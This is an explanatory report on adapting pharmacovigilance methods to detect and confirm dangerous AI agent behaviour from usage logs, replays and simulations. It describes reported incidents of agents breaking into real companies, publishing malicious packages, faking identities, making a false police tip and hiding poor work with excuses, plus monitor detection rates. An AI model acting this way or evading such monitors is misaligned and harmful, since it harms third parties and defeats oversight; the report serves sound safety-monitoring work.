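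*Propensity Score Estimation to Address Calendar Time-Specific Channeling in Comparative Effectiveness Research* discusses how propensity scores go out of date. After a safety warning about one drug in a class, doctors may steer high-risk patients away from it, so the same patient's chance of receiving the drug changes from one period to the next. The remedy is to estimate the score separately for each period. An agent's users may change even faster, because enthusiasts adopt a new version in the first week and everyone else moves to it once it becomes the default. At that point matching may fail altogether, because the few people still on the old version have nobody comparable on the new one.

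None of these methods can adjust for unrecorded factors. Moride and colleagues had no data on smoking or alcohol, which affect both bleeding and the choice of painkiller. The bias from unrecorded factors can be small, though. *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies* describes a survey in which COX-2 users were more likely than nonusers to smoke and to be obese. The investigators estimated that these differences, together with a difference in education, biased the result by only 2%. A developer could similarly survey a few thousand users, asking for example whether the agent can reach live company systems, and calculate how much of a signal the answers could explain.

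### Comparing users with themselves

Developers can also compare each user's sessions before and after the user switches versions. A user's job, company and general level of caution usually stay the same over a few weeks, so they cancel out even if the developer never recorded them. If 10,000 users each ran 100 sessions on each version, and the rate was 6 events per 100,000 sessions, there would be about 60 events for each version.

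People often switch versions for reasons that can distort a before-and-after comparison. In one analysis from *Gastrointestinal toxicity among patients taking selective COX‐2 inhibitors or conventional NSAIDs*, a study of about 80,000 Dutch patients, adding a stomach-protecting medicine to an older painkiller seemed to raise the risk of serious stomach complications by 25%. This was probably because patients with stomach trouble were the ones who got the extra medicine. An agent's users might similarly switch versions after losing some branches. The weeks before the switch would then contain unusually many deletions, making the new version look safer than it is. Other users might switch because they are starting a harder project, which would make the new version look worse.

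Leaving out the days just before and after the switch reduces the problem. The developer can also compare people who switched with people who didn't over the same weeks. If deletions per 100,000 sessions rose from 6 to 9 among those who switched and from 6 to 8 among those who didn't, most of the increase was not caused by the version. The comparison also accounts for gradual changes in habits, such as growing use of automatic approval, as long as both groups change at a similar pace.

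Making a new version the default for everyone on one date keeps users' reasons for switching from affecting the comparison between versions, but anything else that changed on that date, including the monitor, could also explain a difference in measured behavior.

### Events that the version cannot affect

A developer can also look for hidden differences between users by counting something that the agent could not have influenced. In the swine flu study, Schuemie and colleagues used conditions such as a bruised toe. For agents, the user's first message is a good place to look, because the user writes it before the agent has done anything. Some possible comparison events are:

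- a first message that asks for work on a live system
- a project that already contained passwords in plain text when the session began
- a session that began outside working hours.

If the first message mentions a live system twice as often among B's users as among A's, B's users are doing riskier work, and an apparent doubling of dangerous deletions is much less alarming. If the comparison events are equally common in both groups, confounding is less likely, but only for the differences those events reflect. For example, starting work at midnight may reflect a user's fatigue but not the value of the data at stake. The first message can also fail as a comparison event if people write bolder requests because they have heard the new version is better.

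### Randomizing a release

Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded differences between users. If a developer randomly chooses which accounts get the new version first, and both groups are large, they will have nearly the same mix of experts, novices, careful people and reckless ones.

Regulators can rarely assign a drug at random once it is on the market, because doctors and patients choose the treatment. A trial has to recruit volunteers, obtain their consent and follow them for months, and even large trials produce few events. One of the largest trials that Moore and colleagues reviewed recorded 283 cases of the stomach complications it was designed to count. An AI developer controls which version its servers run and often releases new versions in stages anyway. Choosing at random which accounts get the new version first takes little more effort than choosing them by country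 or asking for volunteers. It is also easier to justify ethically than many drug trials, as long as the developer would have been willing to release the new version to everyone.

Rare events still require a great deal of use. With two groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level requires roughly

n = 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₀)/(λ₁ − λ₀)²

sessions in each group, where λ₀ is the old version's rate per session and λ₁ the new version's. The table assumes a base rate of 1 in 100,000 sessions and users who run 20 sessions a week (both invented).

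| True increase | Sessions needed in each group | Users needed in each group for a one-week test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 43 million | 2.2 million |
| 1.5 times | 7.9 million | 390,000 |
| 2 times | 2.4 million | 120,000 |
| 3 times | 790,000 | 39,000 |

For an event that occurs once in a million sessions, all of these numbers are ten times as large.

A cautious developer would start by giving the new version to far fewer than half its users. If it has 10 million sessions a day and gives the new version to 1% of accounts, it will know the old version's event rate very precisely and need about 1.6 million sessions with the new version to detect a doubling. That takes 16 days, during which the new version would cause about 32 events if the rate had doubled, compared with 16 for the old version. A 10% release would take less than two days but cause about as many events, because the number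 of sessions needed hardly changes. The main benefit of the slower release is that investigators have more time to notice a severe event and stop the release.

If people assigned to the new version can return to the old one, the developer should still compare the groups as assigned, since those who went back may differ from those who stayed. But if half of the new group's sessions use the old version, a doubling of risk appears as an increase of only 1.5 times, and the test needs more than three times as many sessions. Users who know they have the newest model may also give it harder tasks. That is a real effect of the release, but it isn't evidence that the model is more reckless on the same task.

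Because colleagues share servers and settings, randomizing whole companies can be better, but the test needs more sessions. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per company and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same company. With 4,000 sessions per company and a correlation of 0.001, the test needs five times as many sessions.

Very large customers are a further difficulty. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If use is similarly concentrated, assigning each customer by coin toss could easily put most of these five customers' use in one group, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that all five would be in the same group. The developer could instead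 randomize within each of these customers, by team or by user.

### Who is missing from the data

All these methods apply only to sessions the developer can analyze, and some of the most important users' sessions may not be among them. Some companies have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data. Individuals can decline to have their data used to improve AI systems. According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, people without an enterprise account apparently can't delete individual coding sessions from the developer's servers. Someone who has pasted a secret into a session can only delete the account, or turn off the data-use setting and wait out the storage period, which is 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI.

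People with secrets to protect have a particular reason to opt out of having their sessions searched. If a developer searches only the sessions of those who agree, as Anthropic did when it compared flagged sessions by permission mode, it may underestimate how often agents look for passwords.

Business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 through usage-based fees, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. McEachran adds that 48% of revenue from January to September came through cloud providers, which stand between Anthropic and the final user. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of revenue over a year, and some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. Revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of sessions, but an analysis of individual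 subscribers alone would clearly miss much of what agents do.

Missing data from some users matters most if a version behaves differently in their work. Suppose individuals account for a quarter of sessions and have 2 events per 100,000 sessions with either version. Businesses account for the rest. Their rate is 2 with version A but 6 with version B, because B mishandles shared company servers. A developer who can analyze only the individuals' sessions will find no difference between the versions, although B's overall rate is 5, two and a half times A's.

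Usage data can also omit unattended work. The study of 400,000 sessions excluded it, although Anthropic describes it as a substantial share of activity. Later data also omits people who have stopped using the agent. If users who lose a week's work tend to cancel their subscriptions, their departure will partly explain a low accident rate among the long-term users who remain.

Customers could fill some of these gaps without sharing any text. A company could use the event records that Claude Code exports to send back a monthly table of the number of sessions, blocks and confirmed incidents for each version. Companies that agree may be better run than those that refuse, but their figures would at least show whether the pattern among individuals extends to businesses.

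### One heavy customer, or a group of attackers

A single customer can make a dangerous behavior look more common in a new version of an agent. Suppose the new version has 60 events in a million sessions, or 6 per 100,000, while the old version had 2 per 100,000. If one customer with 50,000 sessions accounts for 40 of the events, everyone else has 20 in 950,000, or about 2.1 per 100,000, so nearly all of the increase comes from that customer.

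A developer can check whether a signal depends on one customer by recalculating the rate without each large customer in turn. A signal that disappears when one customer is left out is weak evidence about other users, but it may still be real. The customer could have an unusual server that causes the agent to make mistakes, or it could be the first to use a feature that everyone will have next month. Somebody should read those 40 sessions before dismissing the signal.

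The effect of attackers is harder to separate out because they may spread their work over many accounts. If one group gives the same instructions to agents on 200 accounts, and each agent searches for passwords in one session, the log looks as if 200 unrelated users had the same problem. Attackers may also prefer a new version because it is more capable, or because they think its safeguards are weaker. Once the developer closes their accounts, the rate of dangerous behavior falls, and an engineer who changed the model that week might wrongly conclude that the change caused the drop.

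Separating what the user asked for from what the agent did on its own initiative helps a good deal, but it can fail because attackers often disguise their requests as ordinary development work. The developer can use shared wording, payment details or timing to identify accounts that belong together and count them as one.

### When an adjustment hides a real problem

Adjusting for more characteristics is not always better. Suppose the groups in the earlier table are long and short sessions instead of experts and novices. A and B have the same users, but B keeps working where A would stop and ask a question, so 80% of B's sessions are long, compared with 20% of A's. Long sessions have 10 events per 100,000 and short ones have 2. The crude ratio is again 2.3, and the ratio within each group is again 1.0.

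This time the crude ratio is the right one, because B causes 2.3 times as many events by making sessions longer. A developer who adjusts for length removes the effect they are looking for. The developer can't distinguish this case from the one with experts and novices using the numbers alone. They have to know whether the characteristic was set before the version could affect it.

This can easily happen with the expertise ratings in the study of 400,000 sessions. A model assigns each rating after reading the whole session, based partly on whether the user tends to correct the agent or the agent tends to correct the user. If a new version of the agent makes more mistakes, users will correct it more often and may receive higher ratings. Its worst sessions would then move into the expert group, where accidents are already common, and the comparison would hide some of the increase. Ratings based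 only on the first message, or on the same person's sessions before the release, would avoid this.

How people supervise an agent can also depend on the version. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the survey can't show which caused which. But if a version interrupts so often that worn-down users approve everything, it contributes to the resulting accidents, and comparing only users with equal approval habits would miss those accidents. A developer judging whether the release is causing more harm should therefore not adjust for approval habits. To find out whether the model itself proposes more dangerous actions, the developer should compare the versions' proposals for similar requests, before anyone approves or rejects them.

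## Confirming that a signal is a real behavior

Suppose version B of an agent still deletes shared branches twice as often as version A after the developer has adjusted for differences between their users. The developer now has good reason to suspect B but doesn't know what B does differently. Investigators could get from this signal to a finding in six steps:

1. Check the count again for duplicates and monitor changes.
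2. Read the cases.
3. Write a definition of the behavior.
4. Search old logs for more cases that fit it.
5. Reproduce the behavior under controlled conditions.
6. Estimate how often it happens in real use.

AI developers and testers carried out most of these steps in 2026. Their investigations began with another company's disclosure or a security alert, but the later steps would be much the same after a statistical alarm.

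### Counting the cases again

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, with internet access enabled and the developers' hacking safeguards disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine on July 28 through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

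AISI then reviewed all the runs and listed 19 unsanctioned actions from 10 runs. Most were part of one agent's sustained effort. Even the 10 runs were not independent, because one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A count of 19 would therefore greatly overstate how often the behavior arose on its own.

If the monitor changed at about the time the count rose, the developer should also rerun a fixed monitor over both periods.

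### Judging each case

Investigators need to read whole sessions, because a blocked command rarely shows what the user wanted. If there are too many sessions, they can read a random sample.

Since nearly all blocks are false alarms, reviewers may come to assume that every block is one. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. One safeguard is to have two people review each case separately, without knowing which version of the agent produced it.

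Drug-safety assessors use standard questions to judge whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. One well-known checklist, the Naranjo scale of 1981, has ten questions. Assessors add up points for the answers and rate the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less. The table lists five of the questions, with possible counterparts for an agent.

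| Question about the drug | Points | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | Did the new version choose the action, or was an older version still running? |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug? | Yes +1 | Does the action disappear when the old version takes over from the same point? |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | Yes +2, no −1 | Does the action return when the new version takes over again? |
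| Could something else have caused the reaction? | Yes −1, no +2 | Did the user, or an instruction hidden in a file, ask for the action? |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | Yes +1 | Does the shared server's own log show the deletion? |

The points were designed for patients, and a developer should not copy them, but the questions work well for agents. They may even be easier to answer for agents, because an agent's log can include every command and the time it ran, while a drug report often omits when the patient stopped taking the drug.

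### Writing a definition

A written definition lets different people count the same thing. For the branch deletions, it might be "The agent tries to delete a branch from a shared server, and the user did not clearly ask for this in any message."

Some cases will be less certain than others. In vaccine studies, the Brighton Collaboration, an international group that writes case definitions, sorts intussusception into three levels of certainty, and the highest requires evidence such as surgery or an autopsy. The levels for branch deletions could be:

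- Definite: the log shows the command and the server, and the user plainly asked for something else.
- Probable: the command and the server are clear, but the user's request might cover the deletion.
- Possible: the agent ran a script that may have deleted the branch, and the log doesn't include the script's contents.

Investigators should record separately whether the deletion went through, because a blocked attempt is just as good evidence of the agent's behavior as a completed one.

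The definition should not mention version B or the monitor rule that produced the signal. If the definition required a block under that rule, a search would miss every deletion the monitor let through. It would also find no cases from before the rule existed, so older versions would look safer than they were.

### The searches of summer 2026

The largest published searches of old agent logs began after another company, OpenAI, disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets.

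Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs.

In all of them, the agent was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

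Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered another set of tests with internet access. The transcripts from those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did | How the run ended |
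|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target and took data from its systems | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
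| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The agent stopped after recognizing that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, then broke into a stranger's machine | The agent used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which it screened in two stages (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

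These transcripts came from evaluations, training and other internal work, not customer traffic. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and no statistical alarm was involved. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of most evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. If it sampled 1% (an invented figure), the chance of including any of the seven runs would have been about 7%.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones.

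The first stage suits this kind of incident because an agent that breaks into an outside company will almost always leave a web or network address in its transcript. It would not suit a search for agents that delete colleagues' computing jobs on an internal network. The result also does not cover milder incidents, because Anthropic reported only incidents at least as severe as the first four.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched its old records, scanning around 40,000 transcripts containing almost four million messages.

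Once investigators have a few confirmed cases, they can check what records the same behavior would have left in ordinary use. Anthropic ran the monitor from Claude Code's auto mode over three of the incidents. The monitor would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, so both runs would stand out in a count of blocks. It would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor's instructions allowed. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it received the model's reasoning and about 50% when it did not. A developer could therefore search the same logs twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

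### A false tip to the police

Outsiders often fail to notice an agent's actions too. Before publishing its account, Anthropic reached two of the three organizations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had detected the break-in.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, falsely claiming to have information.

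Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. Their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

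The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A search for agents that broke explicit instructions might therefore have missed the tip, while a search for false statements to outsiders should have found it.

On September 9, almost three weeks before it found the tip, Anthropic had reported the results of its search of 481 million transcripts. It considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, so the search could have covered this transcript without Anthropic reporting it. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior reliably.

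### Stopping and restarting

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction often stop the drug to see whether the reaction fades, a test called dechallenge. Giving the drug again to see whether the reaction returns is called rechallenge. A reaction that fades and then returns is strong evidence that the drug caused it. However, some reactions would have faded anyway, and some never fade. Rechallenge can also be unethical, as it would be to repeat a vaccination to see whether an infant's bowel folds into itself again.

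An engineer can do something similar with an agent by restoring a session to a saved point just before the action. If version B deleted the branches, the engineer runs both versions from that point many times, keeping everything else the same, including the user's request and the files.

Replays need very little data. If B deleted the branches in 40% of replays and A in 10% (invented figures), about 30 replays of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The randomized release needed 2.4 million sessions per group to detect a doubling, because hardly any of those sessions reached a dangerous moment. But results from one saved point apply only to that situation, so investigators should replay from points in many sessions.

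The engineer can also keep the same model and change one detail of the situation. For example, Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's run from around the moment the agent found the real company and added different kinds of evidence.

| What Anthropic added | Replays in which the agent acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
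| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The agent had already described the company as real in its reasoning, and further evidence of this made almost no difference. Evidence that the agent had no permission made a large difference. The agent's error was to treat the attack as authorized, so a developer would fix it by stating what is in scope rather than by making real systems easier to recognize.

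By contrast, signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the server was live and on the public internet, the agent never uploaded its package by the original route, but still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before the next action. It stopped in 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder, and never stopped without one. A warning at the start of a long session may therefore be much less effective than a test with a fresh warning suggests.

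### How replays changed the first account

In July, Anthropic based its explanation of the incidents largely on what the models had written in their reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the model believed this. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It could recognize the evidence as real, but the earlier part of the session seems to have biased its interpretation.

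Replays also weakened the most reassuring finding from July, that the internal research model had stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real. Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when it replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the same model backed away only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was mostly luck. A single transcript can show that a behavior is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does it.

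Replays can also mislead. Anthropic often had another model simulate the responses of outside systems, to avoid attacking the real ones again. Each replay also began after the agent had already taken many questionable actions, which may have made the next one more likely. When a different model takes over, it continues from actions it might never have taken itself, so Anthropic does not treat the results of such swaps as reliable estimates of how newer models would behave.

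### Reproducing the behavior from the start

Investigators can avoid the inherited history by building a similar situation and running the agent from the beginning. Anthropic created exercises with no permitted solution on a simulated internet, where an AI "auditor" controlled the environment. Anthropic then counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

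Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and ranged from 12% to 39% for five other Claude models. With samples of this size, the gap between Mythos 5 and the others is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 31% and 33% could easily be due to chance.

The percentages are hard to apply to real use. The auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, which probably raises all the rates, and Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks or unclear permissions occur in deployment. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. In the rest, it appeared to treat everything as simulated.

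These results matter even though the victims were simulated, because Mythos 5 had wrongly reasoned that its targets on the real internet were simulated too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

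AISI (2026) reports that telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic, however, found that a blunt one-line warning ended the original attack. These results are hard to reconcile, but the scenarios and the wording and position of the warnings differed, so neither result shows that warnings work or fail in general.

Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Pooled telemetry could help settle this, because if the newer models are safer, confirmed cases should also become rarer in ordinary sessions, where there is no test to notice.

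A scenario based on one incident can then serve as a test for other models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test, run before GPT-6 Astra's release. The model carried out supply-chain attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Developers can sometimes also test a suspected cause. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks that reward cheating contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on such tasks and ran it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. This is good evidence that such training can produce the behavior, but it does not prove that the training caused the real incidents.

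### Behaviors that trigger few alarms

Some behaviors, such as doing poor work, trigger hardly any alarms from a monitor that looks for dangerous commands. For example, a developer's staff might suspect that an agent puts less effort into security testing than into other programming and makes excuses to hide it.

To check whether a task's description affects the agent's performance, the developer could give it the same tasks described once as security testing and once as ordinary programming. Suppose the agent completes 20% of the tasks under the first description and 30% under the second. Because the tasks are the same, difficulty can't explain the gap. If an earlier version of the agent shows no gap, the problem is probably specific to the newer version.

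Staff could hardly establish this from their own experience, because it takes roughly 290 independent tasks under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30%. But the developer can use the excuses staff notice to decide what to test.

The case definition for such a behavior must require concealment, because a definition that covered every unfinished task would count honest failures and open refusals as misconduct.

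### From cases to a rate

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, an apparent rate of 21%. The Wilson interval is 11% to 35%, but the true uncertainty is wider because some agents reused what others had left behind. The runs were a difficult hacking exercise with safeguards off, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar rate when people use an agent to tidy up code.

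A developer can estimate the rate in real use by combining replays with telemetry:

rate per session = share of sessions that reach the risky situation × share of those in which the agent acts

Suppose 2 in 100,000 sessions involve a vague request to clean up branches and an agent with access to a shared server, and version B deletes the shared branches in 40% of replays started from that situation. Version B would then delete shared branches this way in 0.8 per 100,000 sessions, or 80 a day if there are 10 million sessions daily (all figures are invented). Replays can estimate how often version B deletes the branches in that situation, but only records of ordinary use can show how often the situation occurs.

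The saved points must be a fair sample of the risky situations. If investigators choose only sessions in which the agent deleted something, they will select the situations most likely to produce a deletion, and the 40% will be too high. They should also include sessions that reached the same situation and ended harmlessly.

Collections of cases lack these denominators. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Twenty-five involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

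Such a catalog can establish that a behavior exists, provide examples for a case definition, and suggest what to monitor. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion may depend partly on how the cases were found, since a case in which the agent successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in the catalog. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

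The catalog can't show how common the behavior is or which company's agents are worst. METR staff picked 18 of the incidents as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in METR's own evaluations. Two came anonymously from companies. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, a split that probably reflects how much detail each company published. Even within Anthropic, the 13 incidents for Mythos Preview and seven for Opus 4.7 don't show which model misbehaves more often, because the catalog doesn't record how many sessions either set came from.

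## Deciding when a signal justifies action

A developer who detects a signal has to decide whether to investigate it, and later whether to change or withdraw the agent. These decisions need different thresholds because an investigation takes a few days of staff time, while a withdrawal removes the agent for all its users. Drug regulators also separate these decisions. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses statistical screening to generate suspicions, and considers a recall or a new warning label when the evidence is compelling.

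### The cut-offs in drug safety

The well-known numerical cut-offs all belong to the first decision. Under the UK rule, which Evans and colleagues published in 2001, a drug and an event form a signal if there are at least 3 cases, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and the cut-off of 4 is just above 3.84, the value for the usual 5% significance level. About 70% of the rule's signals were known side effects, but this doesn't show how many known side effects the rule missed.

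The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The rule it first validated required at least three reports and a lower end above 1 for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that statistical screening could have found important side effects earlier than routine work in about 54% of cases. *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) describes the later version for the agency's database, which uses the reporting odds ratio (ROR) and requires three reports for drugs under additional monitoring, such as many new ones, and five for the rest.

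The US cut-off uses EB05, the EBGM's lower limit, which the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill (2002), in *Use of Screening Algorithms and Computer Systems to Efficiently Signal Higher-Than-Expected Combinations*, counted a signal when EB05 was at least 2, which selected about 41,000 of the 1.2 million drug-event pairs in the database, or 3.4%. They considered these signals specific enough to investigate, but the 3.4% is neither a hit rate nor a false alarm rate.

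Candore gives both kinds of figure for the European criteria, using side effects already listed in drugs' official product information as the test.

| Reason for flagging a drug-event pair | Known side effects found | Flagged pairs that were known side effects |
|---|---|---|
| ROR interval above 1, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| ROR interval above 1, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
| Event on a list of especially suspicious conditions | 19.1% | 15.4% |
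| Serious event with a reported death | 40.9% | 5.4% |

For every 1,000 known side effects, the three-report rule finds 406 and raises about 3,300 other flags. The five-report rule finds 356 and raises about 2,000. Moving from three to five avoids about 26 reviews for each additional known side effect it misses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed side effect does. Some of the other flags may be real side effects that nobody has confirmed yet.

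The usual thresholds don't seem to come from a calculation of that kind. Tan and colleagues describe those for the PRR and ROR as ad hoc. Deshpande, Gogolak and Weiss Smith (2010), in *Data Mining in Drug Safety*, found 41 publications with a clear threshold, and the PRR cut-off alone varied between 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They called for urgent research into how these choices affect the number and value of signals.

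### Why a developer cannot copy them

In the earlier credential-searching example, the new version had 60 blocks and a PRR of 3.0. Its chi-square is about 60, so the signal easily meets the UK rule, and it also meets both European rules. It narrowly fails the US rule, because EB05 is about 1.8 under the invented fit from that section. But the signal was false, since the rate per tool call had not changed. A version that tripled every kind of dangerous action would meet none of these rules.

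Applying the cut-offs to rates per call would avoid that problem, but they would still be arbitrary. A developer would have to test any cut-off on its own records, and EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises repeating such tests as the database changes. Meeting a minimum of three reports is also weaker evidence when the reports come from a monitor that produced 40,000 false alarms that day than when a doctor has examined each patient.

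### A threshold based on costs

A developer can derive a threshold for action from what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the behavior is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. Acting costs C whether or not the behavior is real. Doing nothing costs p × H on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

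If the preventable harm is 50 times the cost of acting, the developer should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A developer that waited for 95% certainty could be accepting an expected harm 47 times the cost of acting.

The probability p that an alarm is real can be much lower than one minus its p-value. In the earlier example of 5,000 version-behavior pairs, only 50 of about 298 alarms were real, so an alarm with no other evidence behind it would have about a 17% chance of being real, even though each alarm was "significant at 95%".

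H should include only the harm that acting would prevent, so it excludes deletions that the monitor would have blocked anyway. If users would go back to an older version that causes half as much harm, acting prevents only half the harm, and the threshold doubles to 4%.

**When investigation is quick.** The 2% threshold assumes that the developer must act now or never. Usually it can investigate first and act only if the behavior turns out to be real. Let K be the cost of the investigation and D the harm that a real behavior would do in the meantime. If the investigation always reaches the right answer, the average costs are:

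- doing nothing: p × H
- acting at once: C
- investigating first: K + p × (C + D).

Investigating is better than doing nothing when p > K/(H − C − D), and acting at once is better than investigating when p > (C − K)/(C + D). The table assumes a loss of 1 unit from acting, 0.05 from an investigation, and 1 a day from a real behavior for the 50 days until the next version replaces the current one. All of these numbers are invented.

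| Length of investigation | Investigate if p is above | Act without waiting if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 48% |
| 1 week | 0.12% | 12% |
| 30 days | 0.26% | 3% |

With a 17% chance that the behavior is real, the developer should investigate first if that takes a day, but act immediately if it takes a week. The probability that justifies investigating is nearly the same in both cases, and it is far below the probability that justifies acting. Replaying sessions quickly is therefore very valuable, because it lets the developer avoid most unnecessary withdrawals without leaving users exposed for long.

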